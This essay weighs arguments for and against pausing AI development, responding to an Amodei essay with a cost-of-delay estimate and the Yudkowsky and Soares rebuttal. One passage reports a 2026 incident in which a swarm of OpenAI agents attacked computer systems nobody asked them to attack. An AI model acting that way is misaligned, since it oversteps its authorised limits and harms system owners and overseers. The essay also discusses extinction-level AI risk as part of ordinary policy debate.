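*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei thinks that authoritarian states would build AI first, that companies can build it safely, and that the benefits are too great to give up. In his earlier essay, he predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

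About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance that everyone dies by more than 0.075 percentage points. A twenty-year halt would have to reduce it by more than 1.5 points. Someone who takes the danger at all seriously should therefore accept a short delay if the time is used well, but a long one needs a stronger case. This estimate attributes all of those additional deaths to the delay, although some of the cures might come from AI below the line.

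Amodei's claim that stopping is infeasible is in tension with his own plan. He wants companies, and then countries, to agree to slow down, and enforcing that agreement would take much the same inspections as enforcing a halt. He could reply that they would give up less by slowing down than by stopping, so they would have less reason to cheat.

His best argument is that researchers now have more evidence to study. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to learn from them. He cites a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. It did little damage, but it helped persuade him that the industry must slow down. A society that had stopped at Butler's first warning would not have had this evidence.

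Yudkowsky and Soares reply that lessons from systems too weak to kill everyone may not hold for the first system that can. The incident counts somewhat against them, since it was a warning and people acted on it. But their argument holds if even one dangerous step comes without a warning, and a minor incident can't rule that out.

Adjustable limits have a further weakness, even for someone who sides with Amodei. A limit that turns out to be too high will be hard to lower, because lowering it takes away a model that people's work may already depend on. Companies could make this easier by deciding before a release which findings would make them withdraw the model, and by keeping the previous model running so that customers can go back to it.
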